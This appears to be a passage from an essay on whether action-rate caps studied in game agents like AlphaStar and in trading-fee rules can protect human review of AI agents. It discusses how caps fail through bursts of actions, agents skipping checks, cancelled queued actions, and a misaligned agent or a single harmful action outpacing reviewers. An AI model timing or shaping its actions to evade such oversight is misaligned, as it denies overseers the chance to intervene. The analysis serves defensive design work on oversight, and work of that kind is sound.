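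AlphaStar's low share of wasted actions carries over poorly to caps that protect oversight. Its interface probably explains most of the result, and its cap did not count repeated orders. A cap that counted every action might well discourage repetition in other agents, as it did for some of the language-model agents that could see how many calls they had left. This would save the reviewer work, but only if the missing actions were useless. A second look at something counts as waste when only effective actions are valued, but it is a sensible precaution for an agent about to delete a database. A cap that counts looking and deleting equally gives the agent a reason to skip that check. Counting only actions with consequences avoids the problem, but someone must then decide which actions those are, and the Indian fee of 2012 suggests that behaviour will shift towards whatever the rule leaves out.

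Reaction delays make game-playing agents predict instead of relying on reflexes, and this carries over in part to oversight. An overseer could hold each action for a fixed time before it takes effect, so that somebody can cancel it. For the agent, this is a reaction delay. It would probably hurt performance little in predictable work, as on an empty racetrack, and much more where other people respond to what the agent does, as in Super Smash Bros. Melee. But a reviewer who can clear 6 actions a minute would still receive ten times that many from an agent that takes 60 a minute.

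Held actions also create a problem that did not arise in the games. The Melee agent chose each action assuming that all its pending ones would go ahead, and in the game they always did. If a reviewer cancels a pending action, later ones may depend on something that will never happen. For example, an agent may ask to back up a folder and then delete the original. If the reviewer cancels only the backup, the intervention makes matters worse, because the original is deleted without a backup. The software would have to cancel all the actions queued after a rejected one, or at least ask the agent to reconsider them. The agent would also need practice with cancellations, which none of the delayed agents had.

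### Why the games might mislead

The most serious reason to distrust the game results is that fair-play caps were not meant to stop an agent from succeeding. DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to win within its limits. An oversight cap matters most when an agent does something its operators do not want, because of a fault, a manipulated input or a goal that differs from theirs, and none of the game experiments tested that situation. The results are also averages over many games, each of which starts afresh. Oversight can fail because of a single action, which a rating based on 11,000 games would barely reflect. Even if the agents and tasks matched perfectly, the experiments would still leave out the reviewer, whose attention an oversight cap is supposed to protect.

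This is a good argument against reading a safe limit off AlphaStar's ratings, but it is weaker against the finding about bunching. The length of a reviewer's backlog depends on when actions arrive, whether or not the agent is working properly. The game agents acted in bursts even though they had no reason to overwhelm a reviewer. A cap therefore has to handle bursts even from a well-behaved agent, and we shouldn't expect an agent with aims that conflict with its overseers' to space its actions more evenly.

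The trading studies also address part of the objection. They cover real markets, where traders had money at stake and a reason to adapt, and the traders' response again depended on what the exchange counted. But these traders wanted to avoid a fee rather than human control, and the exchanges measured message traffic and market quality, not whether staff could intervene in time.

Game experiments can therefore show that a cap is inadequate more easily than they can show that it is sound. If an agent in ordinary play takes more actions in a burst than a reviewer could check in time, the cap's window is too long, and a developer can learn this with little effort before anything is at stake. If the agent acts slowly enough for the reviewer to keep up, the same cap could still fail with an agent that behaves differently, or with a single action that does all its harm at once. No rate limit above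 zero prevents such an action, which is why OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before the system takes them.
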